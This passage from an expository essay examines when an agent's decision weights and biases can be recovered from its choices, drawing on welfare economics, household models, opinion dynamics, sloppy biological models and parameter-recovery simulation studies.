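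The first row of the table of judges is the clearest case where weights made a difference. Regression correlated at 0.46 with the later diagnoses and equal weights at 0.34, so regression explained nearly twice as much of the variance. This result does not fit well with Wainer's view that unequal weights are very rarely needed for prediction. According to Dawes's 1972 paper, psychotic patients tend to score higher on the schizophrenia and paranoia scales and lower on the depression scale. If patients who score high on one of these scales tend to score high on the others, then the depression score, once its sign is reversed, will tend to be low when the other two are high. This may be why the weights mattered here.

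According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 observations per input to beat equal weights on new cases. The diagnosis study had 78 patients per input, but the grade studies had only nine students. In the grade studies, regression reached a correlation of 0.69 on the students used to fit it and 0.57 on others. Equal weights did well there partly because the regression weights were poorly estimated, so their success exaggerates how flat the maximum was.

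### Sloppy models

Many models in systems biology, which can have dozens of parameters, also have nearly flat directions. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes a model of how cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 63 data points. The model correctly predicted the results of new experiments, although the fit left individual parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million. A few stiff combinations of parameters determined almost all of its predictions.

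A model is called sloppy when the eigenvalues of its information matrix, which measure the information along each direction in parameter space, span many orders of magnitude. Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 models from systems biology and suggested that sloppiness was universal in the field. Many modellers concluded that they could not estimate unique parameter values.

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that a model can be sloppy and still have identifiable parameters. Sloppiness depends on the ratio between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, but the precision of the estimates depends on the eigenvalues' absolute size. An experiment that halves the uncertainty in every direction improves all the estimates and leaves the ratio unchanged. Chis and colleagues analysed six models that were sloppy by the usual rule of thumb, a ratio below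 about one in a thousand. In all six, error-free data would at least distinguish the true parameter values from nearby ones.

They also simulated noisy data. One model, a chain of 14 biochemical steps with 16 parameters, stayed sloppy after they added experiments designed to be informative. Under one of the designs, the confidence intervals averaged 4.7 per cent of the parameter values, and the widest was 10.5 per cent. For a network of six genes, they compared designs on the same budget. The design that minimised sloppiness gave an average interval of 22.8 per cent, while another gave 16.9 per cent despite an eigenvalue ratio about 24 times worse.

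In the running model, too, sloppiness doesn't determine how precisely the weights can be estimated. The ratio for the two weights is (1 − r)/(1 + r), which falls to one in a thousand at r = 0.998. The model is then sloppy, but about 100,000 choices near 50:50 would still give each weight a standard error of 0.10. With uncorrelated attributes and only five choices, the model is not sloppy, but the standard error is about 0.9.

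White and colleagues agree that treating the two ideas as synonyms is a mistake, but they add that, in the most common case, a sloppy model also has parameters that the data fail to determine. Chis and colleagues are therefore right about what sloppiness implies, but an observer who finds a sloppy model should still expect the data at hand to leave some parameters undetermined.

The ratio also depends on the units. Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated, so that the ratio is 1. If the observer then measures closeness in seconds instead of tens of minutes, the ratio becomes one in 360,000, and the model counts as sloppy though the agent and its choices are the same. Dufresne and colleagues make the general point that the usual measure compares the effect of noise with straight-line distance between parameter settings, and a different definition of distance would give a different result. Chis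 and colleagues reduce the problem by taking logarithms of the parameters. That works for reaction rates, which are positive, but not for a bias, which can be zero or negative.

More informative experiments can also expose what a model leaves out. Other researchers had calculated that five experiments, selected from more than 160,000 candidates, would determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10 per cent. White and colleagues simulated those experiments, using a more detailed model with 70 parameters in place of the real cells. Fitting the simpler model to the results gave more precise parameter values but worse predictions, because the results depended on details that the simpler model omitted. Similarly, choices that reveal the weights may also reveal that the agent does not add up weighted attributes at all.

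### Pairs that separate the two agents

Accurate prediction is weak evidence for the fitted weights, particularly when the observer tests the model on the kind of situation used to fit it. In the town with the motorway, an observer could assign equal weights to the agent whose actual weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and still predict 96 per cent of its noiseless choices correctly. If the agent moved to a city where r is −0.9, the same equal weights would predict only 62 per cent correctly.

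A model that predicts well may not even be the right kind of model. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2022) generated data on the growth of small tumours from a four-parameter model. Models ranging from two to eight parameters all gave predictions of tumour size that looked the same.

The two agents disagree only about pairs in which one flat is closer and the other cheaper. The agent with equal weights will pay up to 100 euros more for a flat ten minutes closer, and the other will pay up to 400, so they disagree exactly when the closer flat costs between 100 and 400 euros more for every ten minutes it saves. If A is both ten minutes closer and 100 euros cheaper, its score is 1 for both agents, and observing more choices between those two flats would not help tell the agents apart.

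Suppose instead that A is ten minutes closer and 200 euros more expensive. Its score is −0.5 for the agent with equal weights and 0.4 for the other agent. With T = 1, the first agent chooses A 38 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. About 30 such choices would typically make the true weights 20 times as likely as the other set. With randomly drawn pairs at r = 0.9, the observer would need about 1,600 choices.

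The observer can use those 30 choices to decide between two candidates but, as in the earlier example with a single pair of flats, cannot use them to measure both weights. To measure both, the observer needs at least one pair with a different trade-off.

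## Which weights stay unknown however many choices are observed?

An observer who shows an agent the right pairs of flats can eventually tell whether it weights closeness and rent equally or at 0.8 and 0.2. Some other differences in weights do not change the probability of any choice, whichever flats the observer shows. This usually happens because the weight multiplies another quantity the observer does not know, and the choices depend only on the product.

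### Weights, bias and noise share one scale

In the running model, the choices determine b/T, w1/T and w2/T, but not b, w1, w2 and T separately, because multiplying all four by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Setting T to 1, as the examples so far have done, only sets the units for the other three.

For a single agent this does little harm, because most questions depend only on ratios, which are the same whatever T is. The agent in the running example has w1/w2 = 2, so it will pay up to 200 euros more for a flat that is ten minutes closer. Its b/w2 is 0.8, so it will pay up to 80 euros more for the flat at the top of the page.

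Comparing two agents is harder. Suppose a second agent has b/T = 0.6, w1/T = 2 and w2/T = 1. Its coefficients for closeness and rent are twice those of the agent in the running example. It may care twice as much about both, or it may care the same amount and choose with half the noise. Choices between flats can't distinguish these two explanations.

Either agent can correctly be said to have the larger bias, depending on whether the observer measures bias against the noise or against the weights. With T set to 1 for both, which measures it against the noise, the second agent's bias is 0.6 and the running agent's is 0.4. The second agent picks the top one of two identical flats 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the running agent. If the observer instead scales each agent's weights to add up to 1, the second agent's bias is the smaller, at 0.20 compared with 0.27. The second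 agent will also pay less for the top position, 60 euros compared with the running agent's 80.

Comparing one agent at two times requires the same care. If all three coefficients fall by a third when the agent is tired, its choices may have become noisier, or it may care less about everything. If only the coefficient for rent falls, the agent's priorities have changed, because extra noise would have lowered the other coefficients too.

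### Components without a unit

The observer can recover the exchange rate between closeness and rent only because minutes and euros are measurable. Many models instead add up components that an outsider can't measure, such as how satisfied each member of a couple would be with a flat. Suppose the couple's score is 0.5·u1 + 0.5·u2, where u1 and u2 are their satisfactions. We could change the scales so that every value of u1 is multiplied by 0.625 and every value of u2 by 2.5. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the new scales would then give the same score, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

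In general, w·u equals (w/c)·(c·u) for any positive c, so each weight can take any positive value if its component is rescaled to match. Observed choices therefore no longer determine even the ratio of the weights. When the components were minutes and euros, the agents with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) disagreed about some pairs of flats, but here both sets of weights describe the same couple.

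If the couple leans towards the top of the page, the observer can still measure that bias by showing each pair of flats in both orders and averaging the log-odds. This gives b/T, the bias relative to the couple's noise, without any knowledge of the components. With more choices, the observer can estimate b/T more precisely while still learning only the signs of the couple's weights.

### The dispute over Harsanyi's weights

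A long argument in welfare economics is about this missing scale. It began with a theorem in John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Suppose Ann is indifferent between getting some outcome for sure and a lottery that gives her best outcome with a 70 per cent chance and her worst otherwise. The sure outcome then has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 for her worst to 1 for her best. Her utilities would represent the same preferences if they were all multiplied by a positive number or had the same constant added to them.

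Harsanyi imagined a judge who ranks outcomes for society as a whole. He proved that if the judge and every individual rank lotteries by expected utility, and the judge is indifferent whenever all the individuals are, then the judge's utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) write this as W = Σβ_i·U_i + γ in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi took the result as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

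Suppose an observer knows the judge's ranking of every lottery. If the observer scores Ann and Ben each from 0 to 1, the ranking implies weights of 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben. If the observer instead scores Ann from 0 to 1.6 and Ben from 0 to 0.4, the same ranking implies equal weights. The observer therefore can't tell whether the judge favours Ann four to one or treats the two equally and believes that Ann has four times as much at stake.

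D'Aspremont and Mongin describe three problems with the weights, two of which have simple remedies. Some weights may be zero or negative, unless the judge prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. The weights may also fail to be unique. If Ann and Ben have identical preferences, only the sum of their weights is determined, just as with two perfectly correlated attributes. The weights are unique if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not.

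The economist Amartya Sen raised the remaining problem, which is that the weights depend on the utility scales chosen. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates two issues that critics had treated as one. The first is how to compare utilities between people. Each person's VNM utilities come from that person's own ranking, so they provide no common unit for comparing Ann's gains with Ben's. Harsanyi's theorems therefore support at most a weighted utilitarianism. Greaves accepts this criticism but defends Harsanyi on the other issue.

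The other issue is whether VNM utility measures even one person's well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that nothing in the theorem shows that it does. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, formally state the objection that any increasing function of a person's utility ranks outcomes in the same order. If well-being is a curved function of VNM utility, the judge who adds up VNM utilities is not adding up well-being.

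For example, VNM utility might be the square root of well-being. A judge who adds up VNM utilities would count a rise in someone's well-being from 1 to 2 as a gain of 0.41, but a rise from 9 to 10 as only 0.16. The same choices fit a judge who maximises total well-being and one who gives priority to the worst off. Without a scale for well-being, the observer cannot recover the form of the rule, let alone the weights.

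Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was a "camouflage operation", because Sen would use VNM utilities to represent people's interests in the formula while refusing to call those utilities welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi better. She argues that words such as "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt the VNM scale, and the disagreement is about the meaning of a word. If she is right, people's choices could not have revealed the true scale of well-being, because there wasn't one.

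Fleurbaey and Mongin try to derive the scale. They assume a utilitarian who already ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, and whose ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The utilitarian's score is then both a function of the total and a sum of separate functions, one for each person:

f(z1 + … + zn) = f1(z1) + … + fn(zn)

Under mild conditions, only straight lines with a common slope satisfy this equation, so each person's well-being must be a VNM utility. Any other judge who meets Harsanyi's conditions then maximises a weighted sum of the same utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they do not show that the weights are equal. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that another reply, by Broome and Risse, rests on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he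 does not think the reply rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain weights that are unique up to a common factor. Mongin (1994) had quoted Sen's demand for independently formulated individual utilities and weights with an "invariance property". To meet this demand, their version of the theorem gives the judge people's numerical utilities instead of their preferences. The judge has a ranking for every possible choice of scales, and doubling Ann's numbers can change that ranking. An observer who could see all these rankings could work out the weights, but a real judge's choices show only one of them. If swapping people's names must also make no difference, all the weights are equal. But this is a moral requirement on the judge, and the observer cannot infer from it how an actual judge weights people.

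### Bargaining power in a household

Economists who study households have even less evidence, since they often see only the household's total purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, assume only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no change would benefit one member without harming another. Such a household can be modelled as maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. These Pareto weights represent bargaining power and can change with prices and income.

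Chiappori and Ekeland show that total purchases do not identify the general version of this model. But if each member has at least one good that he or she does not consume, an outsider can recover the parts of the structure that matter for welfare, for all parameter values except a negligible set. In an earlier version of the article, they also discuss "distribution factors", variables that affect purchases only by affecting how the household decides. A change in divorce law might be one.

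A worked example in Chiappori and Ekeland's *Supplement to "The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior"* (2009) uses logarithmic utilities and Pareto weights that add up to 1. A simpler version, without shared goods, shows what makes the weights identifiable. Each member's Pareto weight equals their share of the budget, and they spend a fixed fraction of that share on each good. Only the first member buys books, spending 40 per cent of her share on them, and only the second buys sports equipment, spending 50 per cent of his.

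With equal weights, the household spends 20 per cent of its budget on books and 25 per cent on sport. An outsider cannot infer the weights from these figures, because weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would produce the same purchases if the first member spent half her money on books and the second spent about 42 per cent of his on sport.

Now a change in the law raises the first member's weight to 0.75, and the household spends 30 per cent on books and 12.5 per cent on sport. Let a1 be the fraction of her money that the first member spends on books, and a2 the fraction of his that the second spends on sport. Because the two weights add up to 1 both before and after the change,

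0.20/a1 + 0.25/a2 = 1 and 0.30/a1 + 0.125/a2 = 1

The only solution is a1 = 0.4 and a2 = 0.5, which gives the first member a weight of 0.5 before the change and 0.75 after it. If the weights had never changed, the exclusive goods would not have been enough to identify them, so a household with constant weights is one of the exceptions that "generically" allows for.

The weights of 0.5 and 0.75 still depend on how the example scales each utility function. Doubling the first member's utilities and halving her weight relative to her partner's would leave every purchase unchanged. But the change in the law tripled her relative weight, from 1:1 to 3:1 on the example's scale, and it would have tripled on any other scale too. The outsider also learns how the couple divide their money, which doesn't depend on how either utility function is scaled.

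Identifying the weights requires some information besides purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, show that we cannot even tell from a group's total purchases whether its members consume goods privately or share them.

### Members of a logarithmic pool

A group can also combine its members' probabilities rather than their utilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neural network as a group of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. They combine these by logarithmic pooling, in which the probability of an outcome o is

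P(o) = P1(o)^β1 × … × Pn(o)^βn / Z

The weights β_i are non-negative and add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and comparing each outcome with a reference outcome o′ removes Z:

ln(P(o)/P(o′)) = β1·ln(P1(o)/P1(o′)) + … + βn·ln(Pn(o)/Pn(o′))

If the observer knows every member's distribution, this is one linear equation in the weights for each outcome other than o′. The equations have a single solution only if the members' log-probabilities are linearly independent up to constants, meaning that no multipliers c1, …, cn, other than all zeros, make c1·ln P1(o) + … + cn·ln Pn(o) the same for every outcome. Adding such multipliers to the weights would leave the pool unchanged. With K outcomes there are K − 1 equations, which can determine the weights of at most K − 1 members.

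The weights must add up to 1, which gives one more equation. This equation allows for one more member and rules out any multipliers that do not add up to zero. It does not help if two members have identical distributions, because we can then determine only their combined weight.

If the observer does not know the members' distributions, the same problem arises as with the couple's satisfactions. Suppose one member gives an outcome a probability of 80 per cent and another gives it 30 per cent. With equal weights, the pool gives it 57 per cent. Raising the first distribution to the power 0.625 and the second to the power 2.5, and rescaling each to add up to 1, changes these probabilities to about 70 and 11 per cent. Pooling the new distributions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 also gives 57 per cent.

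Lee and colleagues prove a stronger result. For any pooled distribution without zero probabilities, and any weights of which at least two are positive, there are members that produce that distribution with those weights and that all differ from one another and from the pool. The pool alone is therefore no evidence about the weights. Even when the observer knows some of the members, if at least two others remain unknown, almost any weights can still reproduce the pool with suitable distributions for the unknown members.

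Observed choices don't determine the number of members either. Lee and colleagues show that splitting a member into submembers leaves the pool unchanged if the submembers' weights add up to the original weight and their pool equals the original member. For instance, two submembers, one at 88 per cent with a weight of 0.3 and one at 61 per cent with a weight of 0.2, could replace the member at 80 per cent with a weight of 0.5.

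Lee and colleagues use their framework to study how "personas" in a language model strengthen or weaken one another, but they caution that the components need not correspond to identifiable parts of the network. The splitting result supports this caution, because if one set of personas reproduces a model's output exactly, infinitely many others do too. The weights can be recovered when the parts can be observed separately. For example, in an ensemble that adds the logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) of several networks, an engineer can read each network's distribution and solve the equations above.

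### Mixtures of types

In a logarithmic pool, every member with a positive weight influences every choice. In a mixture, a single member makes each choice, and the weights are the proportions in which different types of agent occur. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, write this as

p = Mπ

Here p lists the proportion of choices going to each option, π lists each type's share of the population, and each column of M gives one type's choice probabilities. The types can also be states of mind of a single person who chooses repeatedly.

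When M is known, the observer can recover any π if and only if the columns of M are linearly independent. Equivalently, the rank of M must equal the number of types (the rank condition), so there must be at least as many options as types. Unlike in logarithmic pooling, knowing that the shares add up to 1 doesn't help, because each column of M already adds up to 1.

The condition fails in a simple case with two flats and three types of tenant. One type always takes the first flat, another always takes the second, and the third tosses a coin. The coin-tosser's column is the average of the other two, so a population made up entirely of coin-tossers chooses each flat as often as one split evenly between the other two types.

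The condition holds in a model of limited attention that Kops and colleagues discuss. Suppose all tenants rank three flats the same way, but some look at one flat, some at two and some at all three, with every selection of the same size equally likely. A tenant who looks at one flat takes each flat a third of the time. A tenant who looks at two takes the best flat two-thirds of the time and the middle one a third of the time. A tenant who looks at all three always takes the best.

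If the best, middle and worst flats receive 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the choices, the observer can start with the worst flat. Only tenants who look at one flat take it, and they do so a third of the time, so they make up 30 per cent of the population. They also account for 10 of the middle flat's 20 percentage points. The other 10 come from tenants who look at two flats, so these tenants make up another 30 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent look at all three.

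Kops and colleagues consider an observer who knows only which options each type could ever choose. Their main theorem is that the shares are generically identifiable if and only if each type can be matched with a different option that it sometimes chooses. The matching guarantees that the columns of M are independent for almost all values of the unknown probabilities, but the observer still needs those values to work out the shares. Their description of the result as identification from qualitative knowledge alone therefore needs care. If tenants who look at one flat took the worst one only a sixth of the time, for example, the same 10 per cent of choices would mean that they were 60 per cent of the population.

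### Stubbornness and agreement

When the members of a group influence one another, the weights of interest are those that each person gives to the others' opinions. In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards the agent's initial opinion. In the notation of Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, agent i's next opinion is

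λ_i·(w_i1·x_1 + … + w_in·x_n) + (1 − λ_i)·u_i

The x's are the current opinions, and u_i is agent i's initial opinion. The agent's weights w_i1, …, w_in add up to 1. The susceptibility λ_i runs from 0 to 1, and setting it to 1 for every agent gives the DeGroot model.

If λ_i is 0, the formula multiplies all of agent i's weights by zero, and the agent's opinion stays at its initial value, u_i. Any weights then fit its behaviour equally well, however many discussions the observer records. The observer can still learn u_i, which plays a role like a bias, because it is the only opinion the agent ever expresses.

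Parsegov and colleagues deal with this by convention, giving every fully stubborn agent a weight of 1 on itself. One of the four people in their main example, which comes from a real experiment, has such a row. That row is not evidence that this person had no regard for the others, because a person who trusted one colleague completely but refused to be moved would have behaved in the same way. If λ_i is 0.01 instead of 0, the weights are structurally identifiable, but a ten-point change in a colleague's opinion moves the agent's next opinion by at most 0.1 points, which any realistic measurement error would hide.

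The weights also can't be identified if everyone starts with the same opinion, because every weighted average then equals that opinion and nobody's opinion changes. Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* that any set of weights is consistent with the data in this case.

The opinion that agents agree on at the end of a discussion can also fail to reveal the weights they gave each other. If two agents follow the DeGroot model and start at 0 and 90, they converge on 60 when the first gives the second a weight of 0.2 and the second gives the first a weight of 0.1, but also when these weights are 0.6 and 0.3. On any topic, both pairs of agents end up two-thirds of the way from the first agent's initial opinion to the second's, so initial and final opinions on more topics would reveal only the ratio of the two weights.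 The two pairs do converge at different speeds. After one round, the gap between the opinions is 63 points in the first case and 9 in the second.

An observer who records every round can therefore separate the two cases. But Ravazzi, Hojjatinia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* that this requires knowing when the rounds took place, and in most settings nobody can observe when people influence one another. The alternative is to use only people's initial and final opinions on several topics.

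In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents' final opinions usually still differ, so they reveal more about the weights, but one ambiguity remains. Suppose an agent with a susceptibility of 0.8 divides its weight equally between its own current opinion and a neighbour's. It settles two-thirds of the way from its initial opinion to the neighbour's final one. An agent with a susceptibility of 2/3 that gives all its weight to the neighbour settles at the same point. The 2020 paper by Ravazzi and colleagues shows that this trade-off between susceptibility and self-weight exists for every agent. It doesn't affect the relative weights on different neighbours.

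If the susceptibilities are known, all the weights are uniquely determined as long as there are at least as many topics as agents and the equations they give are independent. Fewer topics can be enough if each agent listens to only a few others. However, the number of topics that guarantees recovery grows without limit as the largest susceptibility approaches 1, where an agent's initial opinion stops pulling it back.

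Friedkin and Johnsen avoided these problems in their experiments by asking people about their influences. As Ravazzi and colleagues describe, 30 groups of four discussed 15 dilemmas about risk, and after each discussion the participants distributed chips to show how much each member had influenced them. The model's predictions from those weights came close to people's final recorded opinions. The method is impractical for large networks, and it measures the influence people believe others had on them.

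## How well are biases and weights recovered in simulation studies?

Simulation studies show how much an observer can learn from a realistic amount of behaviour, even about parameters that could be identified with unlimited data. Researchers simulate agents with known parameters and usually report the correlation between the true values and the estimates. The correlation is 1 when the estimates increase in a straight line with the true values.

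Few studies directly compare how well biases and weights are recovered. Of six recent studies on route choice, effort, mood, motivation and decisions under uncertainty, only two fit both a bias (a constant lean towards an option) and a set of weights to the same choices, and only one of those gives a separate recovery figure for each. It found better recovery for the biases, but this result depends partly on which true values the researchers simulated.

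### A bias and a weight fitted to the same choices

Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, modelled drivers who choose repeatedly between two routes. One route always takes five minutes. The other takes two minutes 60 per cent of the time and seven minutes otherwise, but the drivers don't know these odds. After each trip on the unreliable route, a driver moves the expected time for that route towards the actual time, and the learning rate sets how far. The log-odds of choosing the reliable route equal a bias towards it plus the product of a sensitivity, which acts as a weight, and the minutes the driver expects to save by taking it.

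The observer can't see those expected minutes. In one of Sfeir and colleagues' examples, a driver expects routes A and B to take 25 minutes each, has a bias of 1 towards B and a sensitivity of 1 per minute, and picks B 73 per cent of the time. After a trip on B that takes 30 minutes, the driver's probability of picking B again is 3 per cent with a learning rate of 0.9, and 62 per cent with a learning rate of 0.1. The observer therefore can't estimate the sensitivity without also estimating the learning rate and the driver's initial expectation.

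Sfeir and colleagues simulated 100 datasets that copied their real experiment. Each had 83 drivers, who made ten choices in a driving simulator and ten in a questionnaire. The bias and the sensitivity could differ between the two settings. They fitted two models by variational inference, a fast way to approximate the Bayesian posterior. One gave all drivers the same parameters, and the other sorted them into two classes with different parameters.

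| Parameter | Correlation, one class | Correlation, two classes | R², two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the simulator | 0.97 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Change in bias in the questionnaire | 0.97 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Sensitivity in the simulator | 0.94 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Sensitivity in the questionnaire | 0.94 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.49–0.74 |
| Learning rate | 0.98 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
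| Initial expectation | 0.98 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.87–0.88 |

R² compares the estimates' total squared error with the total from always guessing the average true value. An R² of 0.42 means that the estimates' total is 58 per cent of the total from guessing.

With one class of drivers, the biases in the choice rule were recovered only slightly better than the weight beside them. This advantage grew with two classes, when the observer also had to work out which drivers belonged together. But the two-class model has another constant, in the membership rule, which sets how common one class is before the model considers a driver's gender, age, income, education and the order of the tasks. This constant was recovered about as well as the weights on those five factors, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the weights.

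All these estimates used 1,660 choices per dataset, because drivers in the same class shared their parameters. An observer with 20 choices from a single driver would know far less about that driver's bias or sensitivity.

The second direct comparison is in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026). In one of its five tasks, 548 people accepted or rejected 64 offers of one to four points for sorting digits into odd and even, at four levels of difficulty. The model has a bias towards accepting, a sensitivity to reward and a sensitivity to effort. Pike and colleagues fitted it with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which estimates each person's parameters together with their distribution in the group. They then simulated new choices from the estimates and fitted the model again. All three parameters were recovered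 with correlations above 0.75, which they call excellent, so the bias did not prevent good recovery of the weights in this task.

Another of their tasks produced the worst result in the study. Participants watched moving dots that indicated which of two slot machines was switched on, and they knew which machine paid out more often. Over 100 trials, the correlation for reward sensitivity was only 0.46, while the correlations for the other three parameters were all above 0.75. One of those three, an "initial value", looks like a bias, but in learning models the influence of an initial value normally fades with experience, whereas a bias term stays constant. The result therefore shows that a weight can be hard to recover, but it does not compare a weight with a bias term.

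### Sensitivity can be the easiest parameter to recover or the hardest

Models without a bias term can't test the claim directly, but they show why some weights are harder to recover than others. In Jeff Helzner's *Parameter Recovery Analysis*, a simulated agent chooses among alternatives with five features each. Fifteen weights convert the features into the agent's subjective probabilities of three consequences. The agent multiplies each probability by the consequence's utility and adds the results to get the alternative's expected utility. Utilities run from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. A sensitivity parameter, which plays the role of 1/T, sets how closely the agent's choices follow expected utility.

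Helzner simulated 50 agents, each with 25 decision problems of two to five alternatives, and fitted the model by sampling from the posterior. The estimates of sensitivity were close to the true values, but the feature weights and utilities were much less certain. Helzner attributes this to the model multiplying probabilities by utilities. For example, suppose an agent gives an alternative a 10 per cent chance of the best consequence, which has a utility of 1, and a 50 per cent chance of the middle consequence, which has a utility of 0.6. The alternative's expected utility is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The total would be the same if the middle consequence had a 75 per cent chance and a utility of 0.4.

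The trade-off is imperfect because the same weights have to fit every alternative, so more data does help. When Helzner doubled the number of problems to 50, the error in the sensitivity fell proportionally more than the error in the utilities. The error in the utilities may have fallen slightly more when the added problems used new alternatives than when they reused the old ones, but 50 simulated agents are too few to be sure.

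Even the sensitivity can't be estimated very precisely from 25 problems. Suppose an observer already knows every expected utility, each problem has two alternatives that differ by 0.5, and the agent's sensitivity is 1. Each choice contributes 0.5² × P(A) × (1 − P(A)), or about 0.06, to the information about the sensitivity. After 25 choices the standard error is about 0.8, almost as large as the sensitivity. Helzner's larger problems give more information, but part of the good recovery probably comes from the wide range of sensitivities simulated. 95 per cent of their distribution lies between 0.14 and 7.1, and an observer can easily tell those extremes apart.

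Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022) found the reverse order in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*. Their participants chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handgrip for two to ten credits. The credits went to the participant on half of the 200 trials and to a stranger on the other half. The value of working was the reward minus K times the square of the effort, with a separate K for each recipient. K is therefore a weight on effort, relative to a reward weight fixed at 1.

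Lockwood and colleagues simulated 25,856 agents and fitted the model by maximum likelihood. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.98 for both effort weights and 0.80 for the sensitivity. The design helped with recovering the weights, because participants could see the reward and effort on offer, and the two varied independently. The sensitivity was harder to recover because its true values went as high as 10. If working is worth one credit more than resting, an agent with a sensitivity of 5 works 99.3 per cent of the time and one with a sensitivity of 10 works 99.995 per cent of the time, a difference that is hard to detect in 200 trials.

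This precision also depends on fixing the weight on reward. When Lockwood and colleagues simulated choices from models with a free reward weight, their comparison procedure generally failed to identify the model that had produced the data. In such a model, the sensitivity multiplies both weights, so only the value of resting, which stays at 1, fixes the scale.

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to three tasks. Participants rated everyday rewards, punishments and efforts, chose between two items of the same kind, and accepted or declined trade-offs such as an effort for a reward. The model gives each item a hidden value and each task its own sensitivity. Only the products of values and sensitivities affect the predicted behaviour, so only prior assumptions fix the scale of each. With 1,000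 simulated participants, the correlations between true and recovered sensitivities were 0.91 for ratings, 0.57 for trade-offs and 0.04 for choices between pairs.

Recovery was better for the hidden values. The correlation between a simulated participant's true and estimated average value was 0.89 for efforts, 0.88 for punishments and 0.91 for rewards. For the spread of values between items, it was only 0.42 to 0.46. An observer can therefore reliably tell that two people differ in how much they dislike effort in general, but knows much less about how strongly each distinguishes one effort from another.

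Jaffré and colleagues also tested a model with several weights on a task in which people squeezed a handgrip for money over 60 trials. The incentive and effort-cost weights both had correlations of about 0.9, but the fatigue weight reached only 0.5. In their model, the cost of effort u on trial t out of N is

Kc · (1 + Kf · t/N) · u²

Here Kc is the effort-cost weight and Kf the fatigue weight. For a person with Kc = 0.04 and Kf = 0.7, the multiplier on u² rises from 0.040 to 0.068 over the session. For a person with Kc = 0.045 and Kf = 0.4, it rises from 0.045 to 0.063. The average is about 0.054 in both cases, so the observer can distinguish the two people only by how quickly their effort declines.

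When Jaffré and colleagues removed the noise from the simulated behaviour, the correlation between the true and recovered fatigue weights rose to 0.97. Noise had therefore limited recovery, which is a problem of practical identifiability, unlike the missing scale in their rating and choice tasks.

### Separate weights for good and bad outcomes

Many psychological models give gains and losses different weights. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) tested whether observers can recover such a difference from people's ratings of their own mood, rather than from their choices. In the basic model, mood equals a baseline, which acts like a bias, plus accumulated feedback multiplied by a weight, with recent feedback counting for more. Some versions add a weighted term for expected outcomes. Others multiply the effect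 of good outcomes by an asymmetry parameter a, or let mood change how a person perceives new feedback.

The researchers simulated 200 people who rated their mood after each of 75 outcomes. With no noise in the ratings, the correlations between true and recovered values were all above 0.86 for the baseline, the ordinary weights and the rate of forgetting. They ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 for the asymmetry between the weights on good and bad outcomes and for the effect of mood on perception. Even when the simulated people had this asymmetry, a model without it scored better in the researchers' model comparison.

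This is probably partly because an asymmetry looks very much like a higher baseline. Suppose a good outcome raises a person's mood by 0.12 and a bad one lowers it by 0.06. This is the same as an effect of 0.09 in either direction plus 0.03 after every outcome. If each effect shrinks by a fifth per trial, the 0.03s level off at a total of 0.03/(1 − 0.8) = 0.15. After about 20 trials, this person's ratings are almost indistinguishable from those of someone with equal weights of 0.09 and a baseline 0.15 higher.

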